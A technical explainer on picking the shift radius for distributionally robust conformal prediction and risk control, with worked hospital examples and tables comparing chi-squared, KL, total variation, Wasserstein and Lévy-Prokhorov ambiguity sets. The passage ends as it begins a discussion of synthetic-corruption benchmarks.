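# Choosing the distribution-shift radius for robust coverage and risk guarantees

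## What a robust guarantee promises, and why it needs a radius

Machine-learning models usually run on data that differ from the data their developers tested them on, a difference called distribution shift. A robust guarantee bounds a model's error rate, or its average loss, for every data distribution within a stated distance of the one used for testing. That distance is the shift radius, ρ. Someone has to choose it, and the guarantee covers only shifts up to that size.

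A hospital has a classifier that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's admission record. Staff check it on last year's records, whose diagnoses doctors have since confirmed, and plan to use it on next year's patients. Last year's labelled records are the calibration data, provided the classifier wasn't trained on them. Next year's patients come from the deployment distribution. The hospital wants a short list of diagnoses for each patient, guaranteed to include the true diagnosis for at least 90% of patients. The probability that a list contains the true diagnosis is its coverage. The target coverage is 1 − α, so here α = 0.1.

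### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns the output of any trained classifier, good or bad, into such lists, which the literature calls prediction sets. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, set out the procedure. It needs a score s(x, y), a number measuring how badly a candidate label y fits an input x under the model; larger means worse. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the negative logarithm of the probability of y will do. The hospital then takes three steps:

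1. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples, with the confirmed diagnosis as y.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q̂. With 999 records and α = 0.1 it is the 900th.
3. For a new patient x, put on the list every diagnosis y for which s(x, y) ≤ q̂.

The coverage follows from exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration examples and the new example leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy it. The hospital does not yet know the new patient's true diagnosis, but the score for that diagnosis and the calibration scores together make 1,000 exchangeable scores, so the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks. It falls among the lowest 900 with probability 0.9, and whenever it does, the true diagnosis is on the list.

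This argument does not depend on the quality of the classifier. A poor classifier produces long lists, but they still reach 90% coverage. That 90% is an average over patients and over possible draws of the calibration data, so coverage for a particular kind of patient can be much lower.

### Other losses

Leaving the truth off a list is only one kind of error. For any chosen loss, the risk is the loss's expected value, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to every bounded loss that can only fall as the prediction set grows. Let λ be a setting that enlarges the sets as it rises, let L₁(λ), …, Lₙ(λ) be the losses on the calibration examples, and let B be the largest possible loss. The rule is to use the smallest λ for which

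(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B counts the unseen example as if it had the largest possible loss. If the examples are exchangeable, the expected loss on the unseen example is then at most α. With a loss of 1 when the true label is not in the prediction set and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction.

In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used images of gut polyps and defined the loss as the fraction of a polyp's pixels that the predicted region missed. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, the loss on the remaining 781 images averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits. The guarantee requires that the loss never rise as the sets grow. Without this condition, the rule can let the expected loss come arbitrarily close to B, as they show with a counterexample. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses losses that don't meet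 the condition.

The rule above limits the risk only on average over draws of the calibration data. *Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Iutzeler and Mazoyer, 2025) uses a related form of risk control that limits the risk with high probability over those draws. The standard versions of both forms need the new example to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.

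### When the data move

Suppose the hospital's lists contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients under 65 and for 70% of older patients, whose records are harder to interpret. Last year 80% of patients were under 65, so overall coverage was 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. Then a nearby geriatric clinic closes, and next year half the patients are 65 or older. Coverage drops to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825, although the classifier and the threshold q̂ have not changed. The rank argument no longer holds because a new patient's score now tends to be higher than the calibration scores.

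This is a covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs X changes but the distribution of the outcome Y given X stays the same. In a conditional shift, the distribution of Y given X changes. For example, if a new virus causes the same symptoms as influenza, the same admission record goes with a different diagnosis from one year to the next.

If the hospital knew the shift exactly, it could correct for it using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of each kind of case next year divided by its probability last year. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues proves that weighting the calibration scores by this ratio before taking the quantile restores coverage of 1 − α. In a covariate shift, the ratio depends on x alone, so unlabelled records from next year can be enough to estimate it. In a general shift, the ratio depends on x and y together, and the textbook treats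 the weighting as useful only where someone can estimate the ratio.

Small distribution shifts can reduce coverage substantially. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) built intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% on nine regression datasets, then reweighted the test data along the direction in which the inputs varied most. This changed only the distribution of X, yet even mild reweighting often pushed coverage below the target, sometimes far below. They also tried split conformal prediction on newer test sets that other researchers had assembled for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image-recognition benchmarks, by carefully repeating the original collection process. Average coverage was 0.88 against a target of 0.95 on CIFAR-10, and 0.80 against a target of 0.90 on ImageNet. Checking coverage on a random split of the original data would have revealed neither failure,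 because random splitting makes the two parts exchangeable.

### The robust promise

A robust guarantee needs an ambiguity set, the set of distributions for which it is to hold, instead of the likelihood ratio. Cauchois and colleagues aim for a prediction set that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α under every distribution Q in the ambiguity set.

The ambiguity set is usually a ball containing every distribution within distance ρ of the calibration distribution. The robust method raises the threshold q̂ to the largest 1 − α quantile among the score distributions in the ball, which is an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores at a higher level.

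The ball in this construction contains distributions of scores, which are single numbers, rather than distributions of whole records. This makes the computation easy and loses no protection, because passing data through a fixed function cannot increase any of the divergences the method uses. If the records shift by at most ρ, so do the scores. Using scores also means that the method does not distinguish between covariate and conditional shift. The guarantee holds under either kind as long as the score distribution stays within the ball.

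The coverage guarantee applies only when ρ*, the true distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, is at most the radius ρ. If ρ* exceeds ρ, coverage may still reach 1 − α, but the guarantee no longer ensures it.

### Measuring the distance

Cauchois and colleagues measure distance with f-divergences. Let P₀ be the calibration distribution, P the deployment distribution, and t the likelihood ratio of P to P₀. An f-divergence is the average of f(t) under P₀, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the two distributions are the same, t is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero.

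In the hospital example t is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger patients and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones. Provided that nothing changes within each age group, these two ratios describe the whole shift, and three common divergences give it three sizes:

| Divergence | f(t) | Size of the hospital's shift |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | t log t | 0.223 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² / 2 | 0.281 |
| Total variation (TV) | half the absolute value of t − 1 | 0.300 |

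The square in the chi-squared divergence puts heavy weight on cases that become much more common. Older patients were a fifth of last year's admissions but contribute 0.225 of the 0.281 divergence. Some authors leave out the factor 1/2, which doubles every radius and would give this shift a divergence of 0.5625.

Total variation is the easiest of the three to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Here that event is a patient being 65 or older, whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.5. "The list contains the true diagnosis" is also an event, so its probability can fall by at most 0.3, and coverage must be at least 0.6. Actual coverage was 0.825, so the bound is valid but loose. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a finer bound on the loss of coverage, using a weighted sum of total variation distances.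 The worst-case method of Cauchois and colleagues excludes total variation because it requires an f that grows faster than t.

A radius only has meaning together with a divergence. For example, a ball of radius 0.25 around last year's patient distribution can contain next year's under KL divergence but not under chi-squared divergence.

All f-divergences compare probabilities value by value and ignore how far apart the values are. If a thermometer recorded whole degrees last year and reads exactly half a degree too high next year, no reading occurs in both years, so the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite and the total variation is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, which is half a degree for the thermometer. Iutzeler and Mazoyer use a variant that averages squared distances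 and takes the square root, partly because KL is infinite when two distributions have no values in common. The drawback is that the user has to define the distance between two admission records, and the classifier's errors may not depend on that distance.

### Two kinds of radius

Robust methods use a radius for two different purposes, and published values often mix them. A sampling radius covers only the error from estimating a distribution with a finite sample, such as the hospital's 250 records from last year. That error would exist even if next year's patients came from exactly the same distribution, and the radius shrinks as the sample grows. A shift radius has to cover the distance between the calibration distribution and the deployment distribution, which stays the same however many of last year's records the hospital collects.

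Iutzeler and Mazoyer centre a Wasserstein ball on the calibration sample. The ball has to reach from the sample to the distribution that produced it, and from there to the deployment distribution, so they add a sampling radius and a shift radius. In one simulation, they had 250 calibration points with five input features and created a shift by adding random noise to the inputs. They used 0.612 for the shift radius, which is the root-mean-square length of the displacement. This is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, since another way of moving the mass may have a smaller root-mean-square length. They used 0.894 for the sampling radius, which gives a total of 1.506.

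The results matched the calculation. At a radius of 0.5, coverage missed its target even without a shift. At 1.0, it was adequate on unshifted data but too low after the shift. At 2.0, it was adequate on both.

The sampling radius in this simulation was set by a rule of thumb, proportional to 1/√n. Under that rule, 25,000 calibration points would cut it from 0.894 to about 0.09, while the 0.612 would remain. The radius that their theorem supports shrinks more slowly with n, and more slowly still as the number of dimensions grows, and it contains constants that nobody can compute explicitly. The rule of thumb is still common in robust optimisation. A radius set by it alone makes no allowance for shift, so a guarantee described as "robust with ρ = c/√n" does not protect against a shift in next year's patients.

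In the method of Cauchois and colleagues, the radius ρ accounts only for distribution shift, not for sampling error. The ball is centred on the calibration distribution rather than the sample. The finite sample reduces coverage by at most a term of order 1/n, and a small adjustment to α removes even that loss.

Their theorems take ρ as given. A user who supplies a value at least as large as ρ* gets the promised coverage, but ρ* depends on data that do not yet exist when the hospital chooses ρ. The 2020 version of the paper ends with a list of open questions, of which "perhaps the most glaring" is what level of robustness is right. The paper offers procedures to estimate a radius from the calibration data, which Cauchois and colleagues describe as well motivated but heuristic. Five years later, Iutzeler and Mazoyer called the choice of radius important and difficult. They warned that the usual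 ways of tuning it for an unknown shift could be too optimistic unless some samples from the shifted distribution were available, and that adding the full Wasserstein size of the shift is often too conservative in practice.

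## How the radius changes the guarantee

A larger radius covers more shifts, but it raises the threshold q̂ and so makes the prediction sets larger. Cauchois and colleagues worked out the exact relation for f-divergence balls. The robust threshold is a calibration quantile whose level depends only on the target coverage, the radius ρ and the function f. Two hospitals with different classifiers and different patients would use the same level if they chose the same target, radius and divergence.

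### From shifted records to a single probability

Scores shift by no more than the records do, because passing data through a function cannot increase an f-divergence. This rule, called the data-processing inequality, also applies to a function that returns only whether a score is at most a fixed threshold q.

Two outcomes remain, covered and not covered. Let β be the probability of "covered" under the calibration distribution and z its probability under the deployment distribution. The likelihood ratio is z/β for covered cases and (1 − z)/(1 − β) for the rest, so the divergence between the two-outcome distributions is

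β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)).

This quantity is at most ρ for every deployment distribution in the ball, so coverage z cannot fall below the smallest value that satisfies the inequality. Cauchois and colleagues call that value g(β).

They also show that coverage can fall as low as g(β). Replacing each score in any shifted distribution with a fresh draw from the calibration scores on the same side of q leaves coverage at q unchanged and, by the data-processing inequality, does not increase the divergence. The resulting distribution raises the probability of all uncovered cases by one factor and lowers that of all covered cases by another. The worst shift in the ball has this form, so the shape of the score distribution does not affect g.

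### The formula for the chi-squared divergence

With f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, the two-outcome divergence simplifies to (z − β)² / (2β(1 − β)). Setting it equal to ρ and solving for the smaller z gives

g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

or 0 where the right-hand side is negative.

To choose a threshold, the hospital needs the inverse of g. It wants the level β for which the worst-case coverage g(β) equals the target. Cauchois and colleagues find this level by binary search, which works for any f they allow. For the chi-squared divergence it is the larger root of a quadratic equation. Writing τ for the target 1 − α,

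g⁻¹(τ) = (τ + ρ + √(ρ² + 2ρτ(1 − τ))) / (1 + 2ρ).

The robust threshold is the calibration quantile at level g⁻¹(τ), in place of the one at level τ.

The two reductions can discard much of a shift, as they did at the hospital whose share of older patients rose from 20% to 50%. Its patient distribution moved by a chi-squared divergence of 0.281. A shift of that size could lower coverage from 0.90 to 0.675, but actual coverage fell only to 0.825. The divergence between the distributions of "covered" and "not covered" before and after the shift was 0.075² / (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.031, a ninth of the divergence between the patient distributions, so most of the change in the age mix had no effect on coverage.

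The 2020 text of the original paper is inconsistent about a factor of 2. It defines the chi-squared divergence with a factor of 1/2 but later prints the formula for g beside f(t) = (t − 1)². That formula is correct for f(t) = (t − 1)²/2. For f(t) = (t − 1)², the term under the root should be ρβ(1 − β) instead of 2ρβ(1 − β).

Confusing the two conventions can make the computed worst-case coverage too low or too high. The correct value for the hospital is 0.675. Without the 1/2, the hospital's shift is 0.5625, and putting that number into the printed formula gives 0.582. Measuring the shift with the 1/2 but leaving out the 2 under the root gives 0.741.

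### What a 90% target costs

The table applies these formulas to a target of 90%. The second column gives the lowest coverage that the ordinary threshold, the 0.9 quantile, could have after a shift of size ρ. The third gives the level that restores the 90% guarantee, and the fourth gives the resulting threshold's rank among the hospital's 999 calibration scores.

| Radius ρ | Worst coverage, ordinary threshold | Level needed for 90% | Position among 999 scores | Fewest examples, average coverage | Fewest examples, 95% confidence |
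|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 900th | 9 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.858 | 0.935 | 935th | 15 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.766 | 0.973 | 973rd | 36 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.992 | 992nd | 118 | 353 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.995 | 996th | 218 | 654 |

Even a small radius can noticeably reduce coverage, because the possible loss grows with the square root of ρ. For a 90% set, a radius of 0.01 allows a loss of 4.2 percentage points, and a radius ten times larger allows a loss about three times larger. Miscoverage can grow by a larger factor when the target is stricter. At ρ = 0.1, it can rise from 10% to 23% for a 90% set and from 1% to 5.4% for a 99% set.

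How much longer the lists become depends on how far apart the highest calibration scores lie, as well as on the level. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving from the 0.9 quantile to the level for ρ = 1 raises the threshold from 0.900 to 0.995. If the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the threshold rises from 2.3 to 5.4. If the probability of a score above s is 1/s, which makes very high scores fairly common, it rises from 10 to 219.

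*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for finite-sample corrections. Raising the level hardly changes the threshold where scores are dense, but can increase it greatly where they are sparse.

### How many calibration examples the high levels need

The last two columns of the table give the smallest calibration set that produces a finite threshold. With the finite-sample correction of Cauchois and colleagues, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × level, rounded up. If that position is greater than n, no such score exists and the prediction set must contain every label. At ρ = 1, this happens with fewer than 218 examples. With 218, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so one wrongly recorded diagnosis could determine the length of every list.

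These minimums guarantee coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. A hospital has one calibration set and may want high confidence that its own threshold is high enough. According to Long and colleagues, the largest of n calibration scores is below the true quantile at a given level only if all n scores are, which has probability levelⁿ. The last column gives the smallest n that keeps this probability at or below 0.05. For data without a shift, Long and colleagues report minimums of 29 examples for a level of 0.9, 299 for 0.99 and 2,995 for 0.999.

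When the radius ρ is large, the fraction of scores above the threshold is roughly α²/(2ρ). The minimum number of labelled examples needed for average coverage therefore grows by about 200 per unit of ρ at a 90% target, and by about 20,000 at a 99% target. With a 99% target and ρ = 1, the hospital would need about 20,200 labelled records.

High levels also make the guarantee sensitive to small errors in estimating the quantile. At ρ = 1, lowering the quantile level by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.9954 to 0.9944, reduces the guaranteed coverage by 1.1 points, from 0.900 to 0.889. For the version without the finite-sample correction, Cauchois and colleagues bound the loss of coverage by c/(n + 1), where c depends on the radius. For a 90% target, c is about 1.2 at ρ = 0.01 and about 11.3 at ρ = 1.

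### When the radius is too small

If the radius ρ is below the true shift ρ*, a weaker coverage guarantee still holds. By Theorem 1 of Cauchois and colleagues, coverage with a large calibration sample is at least g(β) calculated with ρ*, where β is the level the user obtained from ρ. With n calibration examples, the theorem replaces β with ⌈nβ⌉/(n + 1).

Suppose the hospital sets ρ = 0.01 and the true shift is 0.1. It uses the 0.935 quantile, so its coverage is at least 0.935 − √(0.2 × 0.935 × 0.065) = 0.825. That is below the target of 0.90 but above the 0.766 that the ordinary threshold guarantees. The next table gives the same calculation for other combinations of ρ and true shift, again for a 90% target and a large sample.

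| Radius used | True shift 0.01 | True shift 0.1 | True shift 0.5 | True shift 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.825 | 0.688 | 0.586 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 0.979 | 0.951 | 0.900 | 0.862 |
| 1 | 0.986 | 0.965 | 0.928 | 0.900 |

A hospital that knows only its own radius cannot tell which column applies.

Every entry is a worst case, and real shifts are often milder. Cauchois and colleagues repeated their test on nine regression datasets with reweighted test inputs, a fixed radius of 0.01 and a coverage target of 95%. On five of them, ordinary conformal prediction missed the target, while the robust intervals had average coverage consistently above it. The divergences between the original and reweighted data on these five were 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 3.65, all greater than the radius. Divergences were generally higher on the other four datasets, and the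 researchers report that coverage still held on one of them.

The intervals could succeed with too small a radius because the reweighting did not concentrate on the cases they failed to cover. A shift toward those cases, such as an influx of patients with the illnesses the classifier confuses, would bring coverage closer to the figures in the table.

### When the radius is too large

Overestimating the radius never invalidates the guarantee, but it makes the prediction sets less useful. In the table above, a hospital that sets ρ = 1 when the true shift is 0.01 gets coverage of at least 0.986. The extra coverage comes from longer lists of diagnoses, so doctors have more wrong ones to rule out.

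In robotics, a larger radius leaves less room to move. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) plan a vehicle's path among moving agents such as pedestrians. The path must avoid the prediction sets, which are regions around each agent's predicted position. The robust correction widens these regions by a margin that depends on the radius. To keep the margin small, they train a generative model to produce synthetic calibration data for the conditions the vehicle currently observes, such as traffic density. The radius then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic data and the real environment.

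Under total variation, a moderate overestimate of the radius can make the guarantee trivial. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) derives the worst-case quantile for this distance as a special case of a more general result. In the two-outcome problem, the total variation is the absolute difference between z and β, so coverage can fall by as much as ρ and the required level is 1 − α + ρ. For a 90% target, the level is 0.95 at ρ = 0.05 and 1 at ρ = 0.1.

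At that point the ball contains distributions that move a tenth of all patients to arbitrarily high scores. No finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage under all of them, so the list has to include every diagnosis. The hospital's change in age mix had a total variation of 0.3, so a total variation ball large enough to contain it supports at most a 70% coverage guarantee.

The chi-squared divergence behaves differently because it penalises large likelihood ratios heavily. A shift that makes a very rare high score common has a large divergence, so the required level stays below 1 for every finite radius. In practice, the number of calibration records still limits the usable radius. With 999 records and a 90% target, the threshold becomes infinite once ρ exceeds about 4.9.

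### Small movements and large replacements

Many shifts combine a slight change in most records with a complete change in a few. A new thermometer might read up to half a degree too high for every patient, while new software replaces 2% of the temperatures with zero. Aolaritei and colleagues describe such shifts with a Lévy-Prokhorov ambiguity set, which has two radii:

- The local radius ε is the greatest distance that an ordinary case may move.
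- The global radius ρ is the greatest fraction of cases that may move further than ε, with no limit on how far.

In the hospital's example, ε = 0.5 degrees and ρ = 0.02. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that a distribution belongs to the set exactly when someone could produce it from the calibration distribution by first moving every case by at most ε and then replacing at most a fraction ρ of the cases with anything. The replaced cases can all be patients whose true diagnoses the lists would otherwise have included.

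With ε = 0 the set is a total variation ball. With ρ = 0 it is a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest d such that moving each case by at most d can turn one distribution into the other.

To carry the set from records to scores, the method needs a limit on how fast the score can change. If moving a record by one unit changes its score by at most k, a local radius of ε for the records becomes at most kε for the scores. The global radius stays the same, since replacing 2% of the records replaces at most 2% of the scores. Writing ε for the local radius of the scores, Aolaritei and colleagues prove that

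worst-case quantile at level 1 − α = calibration quantile at level (1 − α + ρ), plus ε.

The global radius raises the level of the quantile, and the local radius is added to the quantile's value. In the thermometer example, suppose a one-degree change alters the score by at most 0.3. For a 90% target, the hospital takes the 0.92 quantile of its calibration scores and adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

By the same reasoning, the coverage of an unadjusted threshold q can fall to the fraction of calibration scores at or below q − ε, minus ρ. Here the shape of the score distribution matters. If 8% of the calibration scores lie within 0.15 below q, the thermometer can lower coverage by 8 percentage points and the software by another 2.

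With a finite sample and the adjusted threshold, coverage is at least ⌈n(1 − α + ρ)⌉/(n + 1) − ρ. For 999 records, this is 920/1000 − 0.02 = 0.90. The bound does not depend on the local radius ε because adding ε to the threshold fully offsets the local movement.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on ImageNet. They added random noise to every pixel and replaced 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the test labels with wrong ones, increasing the noise along with the share of wrong labels. The target coverage was 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the changes grew, while the Lévy-Prokhorov sets reached the target throughout. They set the global radius to the fraction of wrong labels and the local radius to a multiple of the noise level, choosing the multiple by trial.

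They also ran the chi-squared method of Cauchois and colleagues, which reached the target too. Its sets were similar in size to the Lévy-Prokhorov sets on ImageNet but significantly larger on MNIST. The comparison depends on how well they tuned the chi-squared radius. They had to search for a new value in each setting because they could not infer one from the amount of noise, and coverage was highly sensitive to the radius. They also wrote the chi-squared function as (x − 1)² but took g from Cauchois and colleagues, so the scale of their chi-squared radii is uncertain.

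The experiment on natural shift used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs whose test images come from cameras in new locations. Several combinations of the two radii reached 90% coverage, with a larger ε making up for a smaller ρ. At that coverage, the prediction sets contained roughly 7 of the 182 classes, and increasing either radius further made them larger than necessary.

### Limiting the average movement

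The radius of an ∞-Wasserstein ball limits how far every score can move, without exception. Long and colleagues note that, for scores, this distance equals the largest gap between matching quantiles of the two distributions. If a single extreme score moves by 100 while the others stay the same, the distance is 100, and a radius large enough to contain the shift adds 100 to the threshold.

Iutzeler and Mazoyer's risk control instead limits the root-mean-square movement, so a few cases can move a long way. Their simulation used a shift radius of 0.612, which allows every case to move by 0.612, or 1% of the cases to move by 6.12 while the rest stay still. The single radius therefore covers both kinds of change, which the Lévy-Prokhorov set limits separately.

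If the root-mean-square movement is at most r, then at most a fraction r²/ε² of the cases can move further than ε. The Wasserstein ball therefore lies inside a Lévy-Prokhorov set with local radius ε and global radius r²/ε², for any ε. For r = 0.612 and a 90% target, ε has to exceed 1.94 to keep the global radius below 0.1. At ε = 3 the global radius is about 0.042, so the hospital would take the 0.942 quantile and add 3k. Converting the radius this way keeps the guarantee valid, but the resulting threshold is conservative.

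Average movement is a more natural measure for losses that change gradually. If moving a record by one unit changes the loss by at most 0.1, a root-mean-square movement of 0.612 can raise the expected loss by at most 0.061. Miscoverage, however, jumps from 0 to 1 when a score crosses the threshold, so coverage can fall sharply if many scores just below the threshold move slightly.

### Choosing the distance

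The same radius can give very different amounts of protection, depending on the distance used. The table compares four distances at a radius of 0.1, again for a 90% target.

| Distance | Worst coverage, ordinary threshold | Change needed to guarantee 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.766 | Use the 0.973 quantile |
| KL | 0.743 | Use the 0.983 quantile |
| Total variation | 0.800 | Include every label |
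| ∞-Wasserstein, on the scores | Depends on the scores just below the threshold | Add 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile |

Among the three f-divergences, total variation allows the smallest loss if the hospital does nothing, but it is the only one under which the hospital cannot restore the guarantee by raising the level. The ranking of the distances by severity therefore depends on whether the hospital adjusts the level.

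Using an inequality to convert a radius from one distance to another can make the guarantee useless. A chi-squared divergence of ρ implies a total variation of at most √(ρ/2), which is 0.224 for ρ = 0.1. A hospital that converted its chi-squared radius of 0.1 to this total variation radius would have to include every diagnosis, while the direct calculation requires only the 0.973 quantile. A total variation radius cannot be converted to a chi-squared radius, because a total variation ball of any positive radius can contain distributions whose chi-squared divergence is infinite.

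How far a change in the level moves the score quantile used as the threshold depends on the data, so it can't be calculated from the radius alone. Long and colleagues show that a small change e in the level moves the quantile by about e divided by the density of scores at that point. Raising the level by 0.05 adds about 0.025 to the threshold where the density is 2 per unit of score, and about 0.5 where it is 0.1.

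The chi-squared divergence also depends on the direction of the shift. It is 0.281 when the hospital's share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, but 0.18 when the share falls from 50% back to 20%.

The best choice depends on what is likely to change. In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) uses examples to argue that no method can handle unfamiliar data without assumptions about how they relate to the training data, and that an assumption can hold in one task and fail completely in another.

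Most photographs of cows show green pastures, and one classifier that has to tell cows from camels fails on cows standing on a beach. If the calibration photographs include both backgrounds and only their proportions change, an f-divergence describes the shift well. A drop in the share of cows on pasture from 90% to 80% has a chi-squared divergence of 0.056, and a drop from 90% to 10% has one of 3.56. If the calibration data contain no cows on beaches, the divergence between the calibration and test photographs is infinite as soon as one appears in the test data.

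A second example is an attacker who alters each image too slightly for a person to notice. The altered images may never occur in the original data, so f-divergences are again of little use. But Arjovsky points out that since no image moves further than a known limit, the altered distribution lies within a Wasserstein ball of that radius.

Balls of both kinds fail in the third example. An outcome Y equals an input X₁ plus random noise, and a second input X₂ equals b times Y plus more noise. The coefficient b is 10 in one training environment and 20 in another, but in use it might be −200. Arjovsky notes that changing b can shift the input distribution by arbitrarily large amounts, which causes some methods to fail. With his noise terms, which all have variance 1, the KL divergence between the two training environments is 100 and the chi-squared divergence is infinite. No chi-squared ball of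 finite radius around either training environment contains the other, or the environment with b = −200.

The size of such a shift is also a poor guide to the harm it does, because the same shift can affect one model badly and another not at all. A model that predicts Y from X₁ alone has the same errors in every environment, so if the score is the size of the error, the distribution of scores does not change and ρ* for the scores is zero. The least-squares model fitted to both inputs in the environment with b = 10 has a mean squared error of about 0.01 there and about 865 where b = −200.

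The guarantee of Cauchois and colleagues concerns only scores, so it can hold even when the divergence between records is infinite. In that case, however, knowledge about the records may give no usable limit on the divergence between scores. Because the scores come from the model, a hospital that replaces its classifier has to reconsider its radius, even if it expects the same patients.

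## Why existing benchmarks do not reveal the radius

Researchers usually study distribution shift with benchmarks. A shift benchmark has a source dataset, on which developers train and check a model, and one or more target datasets that differ from it, such as newer photographs, data from another hospital or inputs with added noise. Running the model on both source and target data shows how much its accuracy or coverage changes.

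To choose a radius, the hospital needs an upper limit on the distance between last year's records and next year's, but nobody has a sample of next year's records. A benchmark contains a few shifts that someone chose to collect, and the hospital's shift could be larger than all of them. Even for the datasets in the benchmark, a drop in coverage gives only a lower limit on the distance, which can prove that a radius is too small but not that it is large enough.

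### Recollected test sets

Some benchmarks contain a distribution shift that their creators tried to avoid. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are new test sets carefully collected for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and ordinary conformal sets missed their coverage targets on them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that people classify the original and new ImageNet images about equally well.

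In 2020 Cauchois and colleagues measured drops in coverage with the image classifier ResNet-50, and the two-outcome formula converts each drop into a distance. For CIFAR-10.1, the chi-squared divergence is (0.95 − 0.88)² / (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.052. The table gives the results for three divergences, assuming that coverage on the original data was exactly on target.

| Test set | Coverage, original to new | Chi-squared, at least | KL, at least | TV, at least |
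|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.95 to 0.88 | 0.052 | 0.038 | 0.07 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.90 to 0.80 | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.10 |

These are lower limits because the calculation uses only whether each score is above or below one threshold. Scores may also have moved without crossing it, and the images may have shifted more than the scores.

The numbers are also imprecise. The version of CIFAR-10.1 that Cauchois and colleagues used has 2,000 images, so a coverage of 0.88 has a margin of error of about 0.014, and the chi-squared limit could be anywhere from 0.033 to 0.074. They report the ImageNetV2 coverage to only one decimal place, so the true value could be between 0.75 and 0.85, and the limit between 0.014 and 0.125.

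Even for CIFAR-10.1, a radius of 0.052 might be too small. Using it would raise the level for a 95% target to 0.987. If 7% of the new images had scores above the threshold at that level, coverage would be 0.93 and the divergence would be at least 0.12. The coverage drop measured at the old threshold does not rule this out, because it does not show how many of the uncovered images have extremely high scores.

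Each limit also applies to only one model. Taori and colleagues describe two hypothetical models tested on the same pair of datasets. One falls from 80% accuracy to 75%, the other from 90% to 76%. If the event is "the model's first guess is right", the chi-squared divergence is at least 0.008 for the first model and 0.109 for the second, even though the shift in the images is the same. If a hospital took its radius from a published benchmark, that radius would depend on someone else's classifier.

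All of these calculations need labels for the new data, since coverage and accuracy depend on the right answer. The CIFAR-10.1 images came with labels, but the hospital will get confirmed diagnoses for next year's patients only after it has used its lists. Once it has enough of those diagnoses, it can calibrate on them directly.

### Natural shifts

Other benchmarks collect data from different places, times or sources. Camelyon17-WILDS contains 455,954 image patches from tissue slides that five hospitals collected and processed. The hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain and photograph the slides. The commonly used version of Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals from four camera locations.

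Data of this kind are closer to the hospital's problem because nobody designed the differences. The user can train on some of the five hospitals and test on another, but the result still concerns only those five. A sixth might use a stain that none of them uses, and the user cannot bound that stain's effect from the first five hospitals' slides.

A benchmark's labels for its parts can also be a poor guide to the size of a shift. Long and colleagues show this with nuScenes, a collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore. They predicted each vehicle's position six seconds later by assuming constant speed and heading, and used the distance between the predicted and actual positions as the score.

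Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the scores. The 90th percentile of the error was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. It differed more by manoeuvre, at 20.2 metres for vehicles driving straight ahead and 29.7 for vehicles that were turning. Ordinary conformal regions calibrated on the straight-driving vehicles with a 90% target covered only 66.9% of the turning ones. That drop in coverage implies a chi-squared divergence of at least 0.30.

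Someone who used the change of city as the benchmark would have concluded that a radius near zero was enough. Long and colleagues explain that this predictor's error depends on how vehicles move rather than on the city. A predictor that relied on road markings or which side of the road people drive on might show the opposite pattern.

Knowing that a dataset contains a natural shift does not reveal the shift's radius either. In the iWildCam experiment, finding which radii reached 90% coverage required labelled images from the new camera locations.

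### Synthetic corruptions

Researchers can also create shifts by altering data. They control how strongly the data is altered, but this does not necessarily tell them the size of the resulting distribution shift. ImageNet-C, a widely used example, applies corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to the ImageNet validation images, with five levels of severity for each corruption.

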